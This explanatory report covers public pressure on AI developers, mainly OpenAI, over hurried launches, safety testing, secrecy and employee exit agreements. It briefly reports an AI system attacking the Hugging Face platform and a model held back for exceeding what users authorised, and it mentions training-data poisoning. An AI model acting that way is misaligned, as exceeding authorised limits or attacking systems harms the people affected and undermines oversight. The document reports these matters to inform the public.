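# Public pressure on AI developers over fast launches, safety and secrecy

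## The complaint and how it can affect a company

Since 2023, employees, researchers, watchdog groups and lawmakers have pressed AI developers to change how they build and release their products. Most of the pressure falls on companies that make frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These companies include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its competitors Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Critics repeatedly complain that developers release products before finishing the safety work and that they hide how they make and test them, including the training data (the text, images, code and other material a model learns from) and the results of their own tests.

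The best-known wording of the complaint about haste comes from Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on long-term risk. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). In September 2024, William Saunders, another former employee, took the complaint to a US Senate subcommittee. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making a biological weapon, but said that the company had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" and might miss such a capability in a future model.

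Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already complained about secrecy in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their protective measures work, with only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an average score of 32% for disclosure of data sources in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic index that scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The report's concerns about training data go beyond copyright, because the data can contain child sexual abuse material and an attacker can plant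 harmful examples in it.

### What an outsider can check

To tell whether a company rushed a launch, someone would need to know how many days the testers had, how many people did the work, and whether anyone involved had the authority to postpone. This information is in calendars, budgets and internal messages. The product is a poor guide, because a chatbot can misbehave after months of testing or, with luck, behave well after a week of it. A finished model also doesn't come with a list of what went into it.

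Third-party evaluators, which test models or check developers' safety claims, see only what the developer lets them see. At the UK's Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Even when an evaluator gets access, Bommasani and colleagues note, the value of its findings depends on how long and deep that access was and whether the developer paid for the work, so those facts need disclosing too.

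Among staff, Hilton and colleagues complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower protections did not help much because those cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks in question are not yet regulated. When employees do speak, it helps to separate what they observed from what they predict. Saunders testified that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen OpenAI's most advanced models. He was describing conditions at his own workplace. His belief that the company would miss a dangerous capability was a forecast, and it deserves somewhat less weight because it came from a departing employee.

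People outside an AI company learn about its safety work mainly from two kinds of document. A system card, which some developers call a model card, describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and is usually published at launch. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which both date from 2023. The two documents are most useful together, because a reader can compare them and ask whether the company ran the tests it had promised and acted on the results.

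The check is only as good as the framework, though, and frameworks differ widely. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation nonprofit METR, shows that xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most other developers, while Nvidia and Cohere emphasize risks in particular domains rather than only catastrophic ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve of these policies, found that developers tend to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. That may be sensible while the science is young, but it leaves outsiders little to check until the risk has arrived. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero for involving internal audit, so their frameworks give no sign that anyone independent of the product teams is checking either.

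### The promises of 2023 and 2024

No general law required developers to publish either document when the practice began. People expect developers to do so largely because of two sets of voluntary promises.

Seven companies made the earlier set of commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the sixth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to publish a report for every significant new model release within scope. Each report would cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The companies could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible.

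In the July text, "within scope" covers only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, including GPT-4. Taken literally, this would let a company release a model equal to GPT-4 without publishing a report. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope so that each company's promise covered models more powerful than its own best model (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The July text also sets no deadline, so a company that publishes its report six weeks after launch has arguably broken the spirit of the promise but not its wording.

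The commitments had little enforcement from the start. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Wang and colleagues later scored the signatories and found a very uneven record. They say a key design flaw was the lack of any mechanism to monitor the promises or inform the public.

The second set of commitments came in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments hosted. Sixteen companies signed, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them all. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, stating what level of risk it would consider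 intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risk below that level.

The Seoul text's commitments on publication are broader than the White House ones, but also looser. In the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promise public transparency about how they carry out the commitments, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share what they withhold from the public with trusted actors such as their home governments. They also promise to explain publicly any change in their approach and the reasons for it. The text doesn't specify who judges what is disproportionate, so in practice the company does. The signatories also undertook to assess risks "as appropriate,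 before and during training", long before any launch document exists. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) discusses who should learn what at that stage.

Anyone can see when a promised report is missing, so critics of hasty launches can support their complaint without access to the company. Neither text contains a promise to publish training data, so critics who want to know what a model learned from have turned mostly to statutes and lawsuits.

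### From criticism to a decision

Criticism has little effect on a company until it reaches someone who can withhold something the company needs or force it to act.

A company's own staff are the nearest such people. Few researchers can build or test frontier models, and one who leaves over safety takes that skill with them and may also become a witness. Saunders, for example, resigned, signed the open letter, and then appeared before the Senate to ask for legal protection for whistleblowers, mandatory third-party testing and an independent oversight body. People who never join are harder to count, but a developer has reason to care what they think. *Two Anthropics*, by Dubach, lists the ability to hire the best safety researchers among the benefits Anthropic gains from being at the frontier.

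Customers can take their business elsewhere, but only if a comparable product exists and they can tell which of the two is safer. The secrecy they might object to prevents them from making that comparison. Investors have more information and more leverage, particularly when a company needs money. In August 2026 ThePrint described OpenAI preparing for a stock-market listing amid a security incident and a series of senior departures, and a prospective shareholder would want both explained. However, investors also profit from fast launches, so their influence does not necessarily favour caution.

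Lawmakers can make voluntary commitments legally binding. The companies that signed the White House commitments intended them to last only until regulation on the same matters came into force, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has since made some safety disclosure compulsory.

Unlike the others, courts can make a company hand over its internal records. Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco industry as their precedent. Cigarette makers had confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research while they paid for public doubt about it. Years of lawsuits exposed this, decades late, and ended in the 1998 settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost to the companies of $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. The parallel with AI is weaker than it may look because, unlike smokers, people worried about a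 catastrophe that has not happened have no injury to sue over.

A company can respond to pressure in several ways, which require very different amounts of effort and sacrifice. The easiest is to issue a statement. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote as OpenAI's chief executive that the company deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny", and The Decoder interpreted the post as a likely indirect reply to criticism of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Publishing a document such as a system card takes more work and gives the public some information, but disclosure is distinct from safety practice, since a company can honestly describe a hurried test and keep hurrying. A company can also set up a new procedure. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI tried to address safety concerns in 2024 by forming a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its own board members. A company can put more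 staff and computing power into safety, which may change a great deal, but outsiders can rarely confirm it. Or it can delay or cancel a release, which loses revenue and is visible to everyone, although the reason may stay private.

Pressure can also push a company toward release. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. Nolan recalls that many academic researchers called the danger overblown, that some suspected a publicity stunt, and that one AI publication wrote an open letter urging release. OpenAI released a partial version and, months later, the full model.

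### The developers' case for speed

OpenAI's own lesson from GPT-2 was iterative deployment, its term for releasing systems in steps and improving safeguards as problems appear in use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the fullest version of the argument. If a world-changing system were to appear suddenly, the only way to prepare would be to treat today's weak models with exaggerated caution, as a rehearsal. OpenAI once thought in those terms but now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. On this view, each model is the best available evidence about the next one. Real users find forms of misuse that developers did not anticipate, while the models are still weak enough for mistakes to be survivable, and schools, companies and governments get time to adjust. A developer that withheld its work for years would then confront the public with a much bigger jump.

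The argument for iterative deployment has some merit. Writing about the first two years of its GPT-3 service, OpenAI said it had learned things about misuse that it could not have learned without real-world deployment, and it is hard to see how else it could have found out what strangers would try. Altman adds that iterative deployment is not meant to be the company's only safety strategy.

The objections mostly concern the size of the steps. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that the method works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and that OpenAI's new systems might differ a lot from its old ones. OpenAI concedes part of this, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, objected that gradual rollouts may expose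 the public to harmful capabilities before anyone has dealt with them. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed the history. He said that OpenAI had also released GPT-2 in stages, sharing lessons at each one, and that calling that caution a mistake shifts the burden of proof onto whoever wants to wait.

Trager's point seems the most damaging because it holds even if models improve gradually. Gradual improvement would be a reason to release in small steps and watch closely, but not to cut short the testing before each step or keep the lessons private. The argument for gradual release also assumes that the danger begins with release. By August 2026, OpenAI was warning in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

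Developers also make an argument based on competition. In Dubach's summary of Anthropic's position, a company that cares about safety has to compete at the frontier, or companies that care less will set it. A careful developer that stops alone loses money, staff and influence, and the public gets the less careful developer's product anyway. This argument depends on whether the careful developer's presence makes its rivals more careful or only adds another competitor. Every company can believe it is the careful one, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found several that measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the group. Saunders agreed that the incentives affect the whole industry and concluded that it therefore needed rules. That conclusion is difficult to avoid if competition does constrain a well-meaning company in this way.

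### Telling cause from coincidence

Critics who claim credit when a company tightens its safeguards after a complaint may be wrong, because the company might have done so anyway. Wang and colleagues could not determine what companies would have done otherwise, even when studying formal promises to a government. They recommend that signatories report what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether they changed their behavior at all.

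OpenAI's decision to tighten its safeguards in August 2026 had several possible causes. Former employees had been asking for greater caution for more than two years. The company cited an incident in which its AI had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattack capability in the Preparedness Framework. ThePrint's account of the same weeks also mentions the departures, the planned listing and a widening gap with Anthropic, a competitor that had pulled ahead in AI coding. OpenAI's explanation deserves weight but not complete trust, because following the evidence makes the company look better than giving in to critics would.

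Government pressure is another possible explanation for a company's changes. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that the government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before its 2023 summit, so a company that published a framework that autumn may have been responding more to this request than to critics. Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, reports that OpenAI altered its plans during discussions with the Trump administration before a release in July 2026, though Altman did not say what the changes were. Once a law requires publication, a company that publishes may only be complying. Anthropic has said that SB 53 formalizes what responsible developers already did voluntarily and guards against their quietly abandoning it when competition intensifies.

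Critics may still have had some influence when one of these explanations is true. For example, lawmakers who write a disclosure rule may have listened to a former employee first, in which case the criticism worked indirectly. The case for a direct effect is strongest when a company does the specific thing its critics asked for soon after they asked, with no new law or incident in between, while competitors that weren't criticized change nothing. Internal records or testimony about why managers made the decision would be stronger evidence, but these usually become public only in court.

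## The 2024 resignations at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a research team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Within a year both of its leaders had left, one of them, Jan Leike, had publicly complained about "shiny products", and the company had dissolved the team. Over the following months OpenAI lifted restrictions on what former employees may say, gave a board committee a role in launches, and restated an old promise about computing power. Leaked documents and the company's own memo confirm the first change. The best evidence for the committee's role is a few sentences of court testimony, and there is little evidence about the computing power beyond OpenAI's own statements.

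### The 20 percent pledge

Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what people intend. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and his co-lead Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and one of its co-founders, argued that existing alignment methods would fail on very capable systems. Those methods depend on human supervision, and people can't reliably supervise something much smarter than they are.

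Their four-year plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To train a model on tasks that people find hard to grade, they proposed having other AI systems help with the grading. They would also automate the search for bad behavior and its causes inside the model, and train misaligned models on purpose to check that their methods caught them.

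All this would take a lot of computing power, or "compute", and OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The promise was smaller than it sounds, because it excluded any compute the company secured after July 2023. *OpenAI*, a long post on the departures by the blogger thezvi, quotes the commentator Zack Stein-Perlman, who was confused that people thought this was a big commitment, given how fast the use of compute was growing. If OpenAI had spread the amount evenly, alignment would have received 5% of the July 2023 total each year, or 2.5% of the company's compute once that had doubled.

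OpenAI also never explained how it would count the promised 20%. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team, who said the researchers never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and nearly everything in the fourth.

It was also unclear whether the compute was meant for one team. OpenAI dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the new team its main bet, and said it expected many teams to contribute. But it did limit the purpose, describing the new effort as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT. A year later, OpenAI described the pledge more loosely.

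### Leike's resignation and the missing compute

The team's position weakened in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire him. A large majority of employees threatened to quit, and Altman was back within five days. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, most of the staff chose something like an ordinary startup, whose commercial prospects would make their equity worth millions, over slow and cautious development. Sutskever gave up his board seat and, according to Kahn's sources, never returned to work. They said he had been the only person on the team with enough standing inside the company to win arguments about compute.

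Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model whose hurried testing also drew complaints. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of work. Leike at first posted only "I resigned". He explained himself in a series of posts on 17 May, the same day Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

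In his posts, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. He thought it should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, robustness against attack, alignment and effects on society. He also wrote that over the previous few months his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which made its research harder and harder to do. He did not mention Altman, GPT-4o or the 20 percent pledge.

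His remark about compute is his strongest evidence because he ran the team and knew what it had asked for. His judgment of the whole company's culture is harder to check, although as an executive he saw more of the company than most researchers did.

Four days later, about six people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's regular share was far smaller than the promise implied. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and that others including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

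Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their equity, and some may have resented how the team had ended. Still, several people gave the same account, and it fits what Leike wrote under his own name. They disagreed mainly about the timing of the shortage. Five said it got worse after the attempt to remove Altman in November, while another said it had existed from the start in July. A shortage that began in November could have been a consequence of Sutskever's defeat, but one that began in July would suggest that the company never gave the team the priority it had announced.

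It is less certain that OpenAI had broken its pledge by then. The pledge had more than three years left to run, so the company could in principle have delivered most of the compute at the end. But it had dissolved the team it had called its main bet and was reassigning the remaining members, about 25 in all, which made late delivery seem unlikely.

Besides Leike and Sutskever, Kahn counted at least six other safety staff who had left, from several teams. Not all of them had resigned, as thezvi's list includes two researchers whom OpenAI fired in April over alleged leaks. By August, nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left, according to a former researcher's estimate in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

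### The reply from Altman and Brockman

Altman first responded to Leike by agreeing that "we have a lot more to do". He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then signed a longer statement. They cited the company's record of warning about AGI, its work to make GPT-4 safe to release, and its Preparedness Framework. They wrote that future systems would act on users' behalf and need much more safety work, and that if OpenAI took longer to meet its own standard for release, "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

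Neither compute nor the pledge appears in the statement. Thezvi complained that it contained nothing new and did not address the concerns, which is a fair criticism where resources are concerned. Kahn, however, interpreted it to mean that the company would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing and less on theoretical ways to make later, more powerful models safe.

On that reading, part of the quarrel was about research strategy. A manager could care about safety and still refuse compute to a team preparing for a hypothetical model, if he or she thought researchers learn most from the current one. But OpenAI had promised the compute for that kind of long-range work, and if it had changed its mind within ten months, it could have said so.

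### The exit agreements

Few of Leike's former colleagues had explained why they left. On the day Leike gave his reasons, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed why the others had stayed silent. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

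Many employees received more of their pay in equity units than in salary. When they joined, they signed paperwork under which they would lose those units unless they signed a "general release of claims" within 60 days of leaving. A general release is normally just a promise not to sue, and the people Piper interviewed had given the line little thought. When they resigned, however, the release was a long contract that also contained the non-disparagement promise and the secrecy clause. The non-disparagement promise covered criticism based on public information, so a former employee might have broken it by telling a friend that a published OpenAI paper was poor.

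*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post about the agreements, dates them to at least 2017 and reports that signers took on unlimited personal liability for any harm they later caused to the company's finances or reputation.

A few days after Piper's article, Vox published a second investigation based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two cases it reviewed, OpenAI gave people seven days to sign. When one asked for two more weeks, a company representative warned that not signing could affect their equity and added, "we're just doing things by the book". An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

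When another former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat, saying he could keep his units but not sell them. Because OpenAI is a private company, staff can sell equity only in tender offers, which are occasional sales that the company organizes. Units he could never sell would be worth little, but OpenAI could still truthfully claim that it had taken nothing back.

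Altman apologized on 18 May, the day after Piper's first article, and said that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, but Vox reported that most former employees gave in to the threat of losing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance and later signed the June open letter, refused and believed he was giving up his equity. thezvi puts that equity at 85% of his family's net worth.

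Altman also said he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before. Vox then found Kwon's signature on a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. It also found Altman's signature, dated April 2023, on the incorporation documents of the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Those documents included the power to cancel units. Gizmodo took this as a sign that Altman did know. The signatures show that he had formally approved the terms, but they don't quite prove he knew about them, because executives sign long legal documents they have not read closely. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked about the contradiction.

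On 23 May OpenAI backed down and wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles reported that it sent the memo to current staff as well. OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and, according to the statement in Quartz, released former employees from existing clauses unless they were mutual. In a mutual clause the company also agrees not to disparage the employee, so people who had negotiated individual terms may have remained bound. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. Ordinary confidentiality obligations stayed in force.

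The tender offers remained a problem because the company could still decide who was allowed to sell. Vox urged it to promise not to exclude critics. In June OpenAI said it would treat current and former employees alike in these sales.

Of OpenAI's actions that year, this change seems the most clearly caused by public pressure. The company gave up a specific practice six days after a journalist exposed it, and no new law had been passed in between. Kwon said his team had already noticed the provision, so OpenAI might have fixed its paperwork eventually. But his remark doesn't suggest that the company would have written to people who had already signed, releasing them from the provision. OpenAI also apologized for "only changing this language now".

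### The open letter, the SEC and the senators

In June, Kokotajlo, William Saunders and the other signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked AI companies for four commitments:

- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and should not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- Staff should have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization.
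- Companies should support open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had granted most of the request on non-disparagement two weeks before the letter appeared. The request about publishing confidential information was much harder for any company to accept, since the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. The signatories answered that staff should be free to go to the public until an adequate channel exists. The anonymous channel is therefore the central request, and its adequacy depends on whether it reaches anyone outside the company.

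The following month, whistleblowers from OpenAI filed a related complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law and protects people who report violations to it. They alleged that the company's agreements had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up government whistleblower rewards. Such terms could be illegal even if OpenAI never enforced them, because they may discourage people from reporting. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The SEC does not usually confirm whether it is investigating a complaint, so it is hard to say what effect this one had. California later gave whistleblowers at AI companies some protection in SB 53.

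Also in July, five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii sent Altman a list of questions. They asked whether OpenAI would honor the 20 percent pledge, stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, and let the government test its next major model before release.

Kwon and Altman answered within about ten days. On non-disparagement, they could cite the steps the company had taken in May. On testing, Altman said that OpenAI was working with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, to give it early access to the next model. OpenAI followed through to some extent that September, when it reported in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that it had agreements with the American and British institutes to collaborate on research into AI risks and standards.

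Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company, and presented this as what it had said the previous July. The July commitment had a narrower purpose, the alignment of superintelligence, and OpenAI had expressly treated the safety of its current products as separate. OpenAI had also said in July that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could fairly say that the compute had never belonged to Superalignment alone. But if "safety efforts" includes filtering ChatGPT's answers or testing the next product before launch, the company could reach 20% without giving any more compute to the research it had promised to support.

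### The Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike's posts, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee. Four directors led it: Altman, board chairman Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Five of OpenAI's technical and policy managers also joined. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had begun training its next frontier model (OpenAI, 2024).

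The committee could only advise, and it included Altman, whose priorities Leike had criticized. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Altman's role might draw scrutiny for this reason.

When the review ended in September, OpenAI turned the committee into what it called an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman, Taylor and the company's managers left the committee, Time reported. Management would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

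That wording does not make clear whether the committee can delay a release if the rest of the board disagrees. The committee's independence is also limited, because although its four members do not work for OpenAI's management, they all sat on the company's board. Tech Brew, summarizing a later New Yorker investigation, reports that Altman's allies have filled the board since his return.

OpenAI also announced in September that the committee had reviewed the safety evaluations of o1, a reasoning model. But OpenAI had released a preview of o1 the week before, according to Newsio (2024), so the review probably took place while Altman was still a member.

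Critics deserve only part of the credit for the new committee. Leike had asked for different priorities and the June signatories for freedom to speak, but neither had asked for a board committee with power over launches. Newsio also mentions that Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were reportedly in talks to invest in OpenAI at the time, which would have given the company another reason to look well governed. Still, the timing of the original committee is hard to explain without Leike, and removing Altman from it answered an obvious objection.

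The committee's authority became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the agreement of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure its business. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, an Associated Press interview from the following week, reports that the two officials made Kolter's oversight a key part of their agreements with the company. OpenAI formally promised to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations. Kolter would sit on the nonprofit's board and could attend every meeting of the for-profit's board without being a member. He said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Even so, OpenAI could no longer weaken the committee quietly, because it had made commitments to two state officials as well as to the public.

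The committee still had four members at the time of that interview, including Kolter, the chair, and Nakasone. Kolter was still chair in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the nonprofit's control over OpenAI.

When the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever stopped a release, he declined to answer, because its proceedings are confidential. He gave the first real evidence when he testified at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had brought against Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had often asked for more information before its final review. The campaign, which has criticized OpenAI's restructuring, accepts this as limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to do its job.

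That seems about right. Kolter was testifying in court about events he took part in, and his account makes it implausible that the committee approves everything automatically. But "sort of formally requested" is an odd way to describe an order, and a request is weaker evidence than a refusal would be. To judge how much the committee matters, an outsider would want to know how long the delays were and what OpenAI fixed during them.

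Later decisions to hold back a model may not be the committee's work. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public because it did not reliably stay within the limits of what users had authorized. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes this explanation to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, and does not mention the committee. If managers now stop unsafe releases before the committee has to, the reason could equally be healthy governance or the security incidents of that summer.

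### Teams and computing power since 2024

Neither the new exit papers nor the committee gave safety researchers more staff or compute, and the lack of compute had been Leike's most concrete complaint. The publicly visible changes in staffing since then have mostly been team closures. OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, as Miles Brundage, who led that work, resigned. The team had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more powerful AI. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team, created in September 2024, and moved its handful of members to other work.

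These closures are weaker evidence of neglect than they look. The Mission Alignment team existed largely to explain and promote OpenAI's mission to staff and the public, so losing it did not directly reduce testing or technical research. People who move to another team may also continue the same work there. In its September 2024 update, OpenAI said it had reorganized its research, safety and policy teams to collaborate more closely, and safety researchers plausibly achieve more when they work alongside the people building the product.

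The same argument could have been made for Superalignment, though, and the sources say that team could not get what it needed. A separate team also helps outsiders, because its leader can resign and colleagues can compare what the team received with what the company promised. Once OpenAI spreads safety work across the whole company, few people can notice that it has shrunk.

Tech Brew relays the New Yorker's finding that Superalignment received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. This agrees with what Kahn's sources said in 2024 and adds a figure. It also fits the least generous reading of the pledge that one of them had offered, in which OpenAI would provide 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the compute in the final year. That year ends in July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that it has time.

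Altman has given little sign that he wants to revive the original program. In the New Yorker interview that Tech Brew summarizes, he described much of traditional AI safety as a poor match for his "vibes" and said, without giving details, that the company would continue to run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". "Safety-adjacent" is even looser than the "safety efforts" of his 2024 answer to the senators, though he may sincerely believe that testing real products protects people better than theoretical research does. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much of that has since gone to superintelligence alignment, counted separately from product safety.

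## GPT-4o: hurried testing, a withdrawn update and lawsuits

Most of the staff who complained about hasty launches described a general pattern. Their complaint can be checked against one model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024, because employees, the company and later plaintiffs' lawyers have all described how OpenAI tested it. The company has admitted that the schedule was too tight, but not that this harmed anyone, and no court has found that it did.

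### A single week of tests

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI's testers had compressed their evaluations of GPT-4o into one week. According to three people familiar with the matter, some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry to meet the May launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the testing had begun. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

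The tests were OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which covers catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were dismayed that the company treated its new procedure as an afterthought.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful for its teams, and that it had held back some multimedia features for more safety work. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing was "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its whole approach. Anticipating the problem in April, he had agreed with Mira Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if tests of the final model found anything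 alarming. The team also held rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities so that work could start as soon as the final model was ready.

The fallback plan makes the party invitations look less reckless, since OpenAI would have had a tested model to launch either way. But the team also had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that the group would have little time to analyze them. Good preparation can make a test quicker to run, but it can't do much to help people interpret a surprising result faster. The review had to fit around a launch date that was already set, which is roughly what the critics had alleged.

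On launch day, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o scored no higher than "medium" in any of the framework's risk categories, the highest level at which its rules allowed a release. It published the supporting evidence in a system card on 8 August, twelve weeks later. OpenAI may have been waiting for the voice features, which it had held back and which take up much of the card. In the meantime, people were using the text model without being able to read how the company had tested it. The delay did not clearly break the White House commitments, which set no deadline. Other models later came out with late system cards or none.

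### From months to days

Held also said that OpenAI would allow more time for the process in future. Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that testers were getting less time. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarizes the accounts of eight people, who said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts the days available for o3, a reasoning model then close to release, with six months for GPT-4. One current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, thought the company should be growing more cautious.

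OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its evaluations more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework. A framework describes which tests a company will run, so this does not really answer the testers' complaint about how little time they had to run them. A former employee told the newsletter that safety work had been hard to follow even from inside: "I could never really tell what we had promised".

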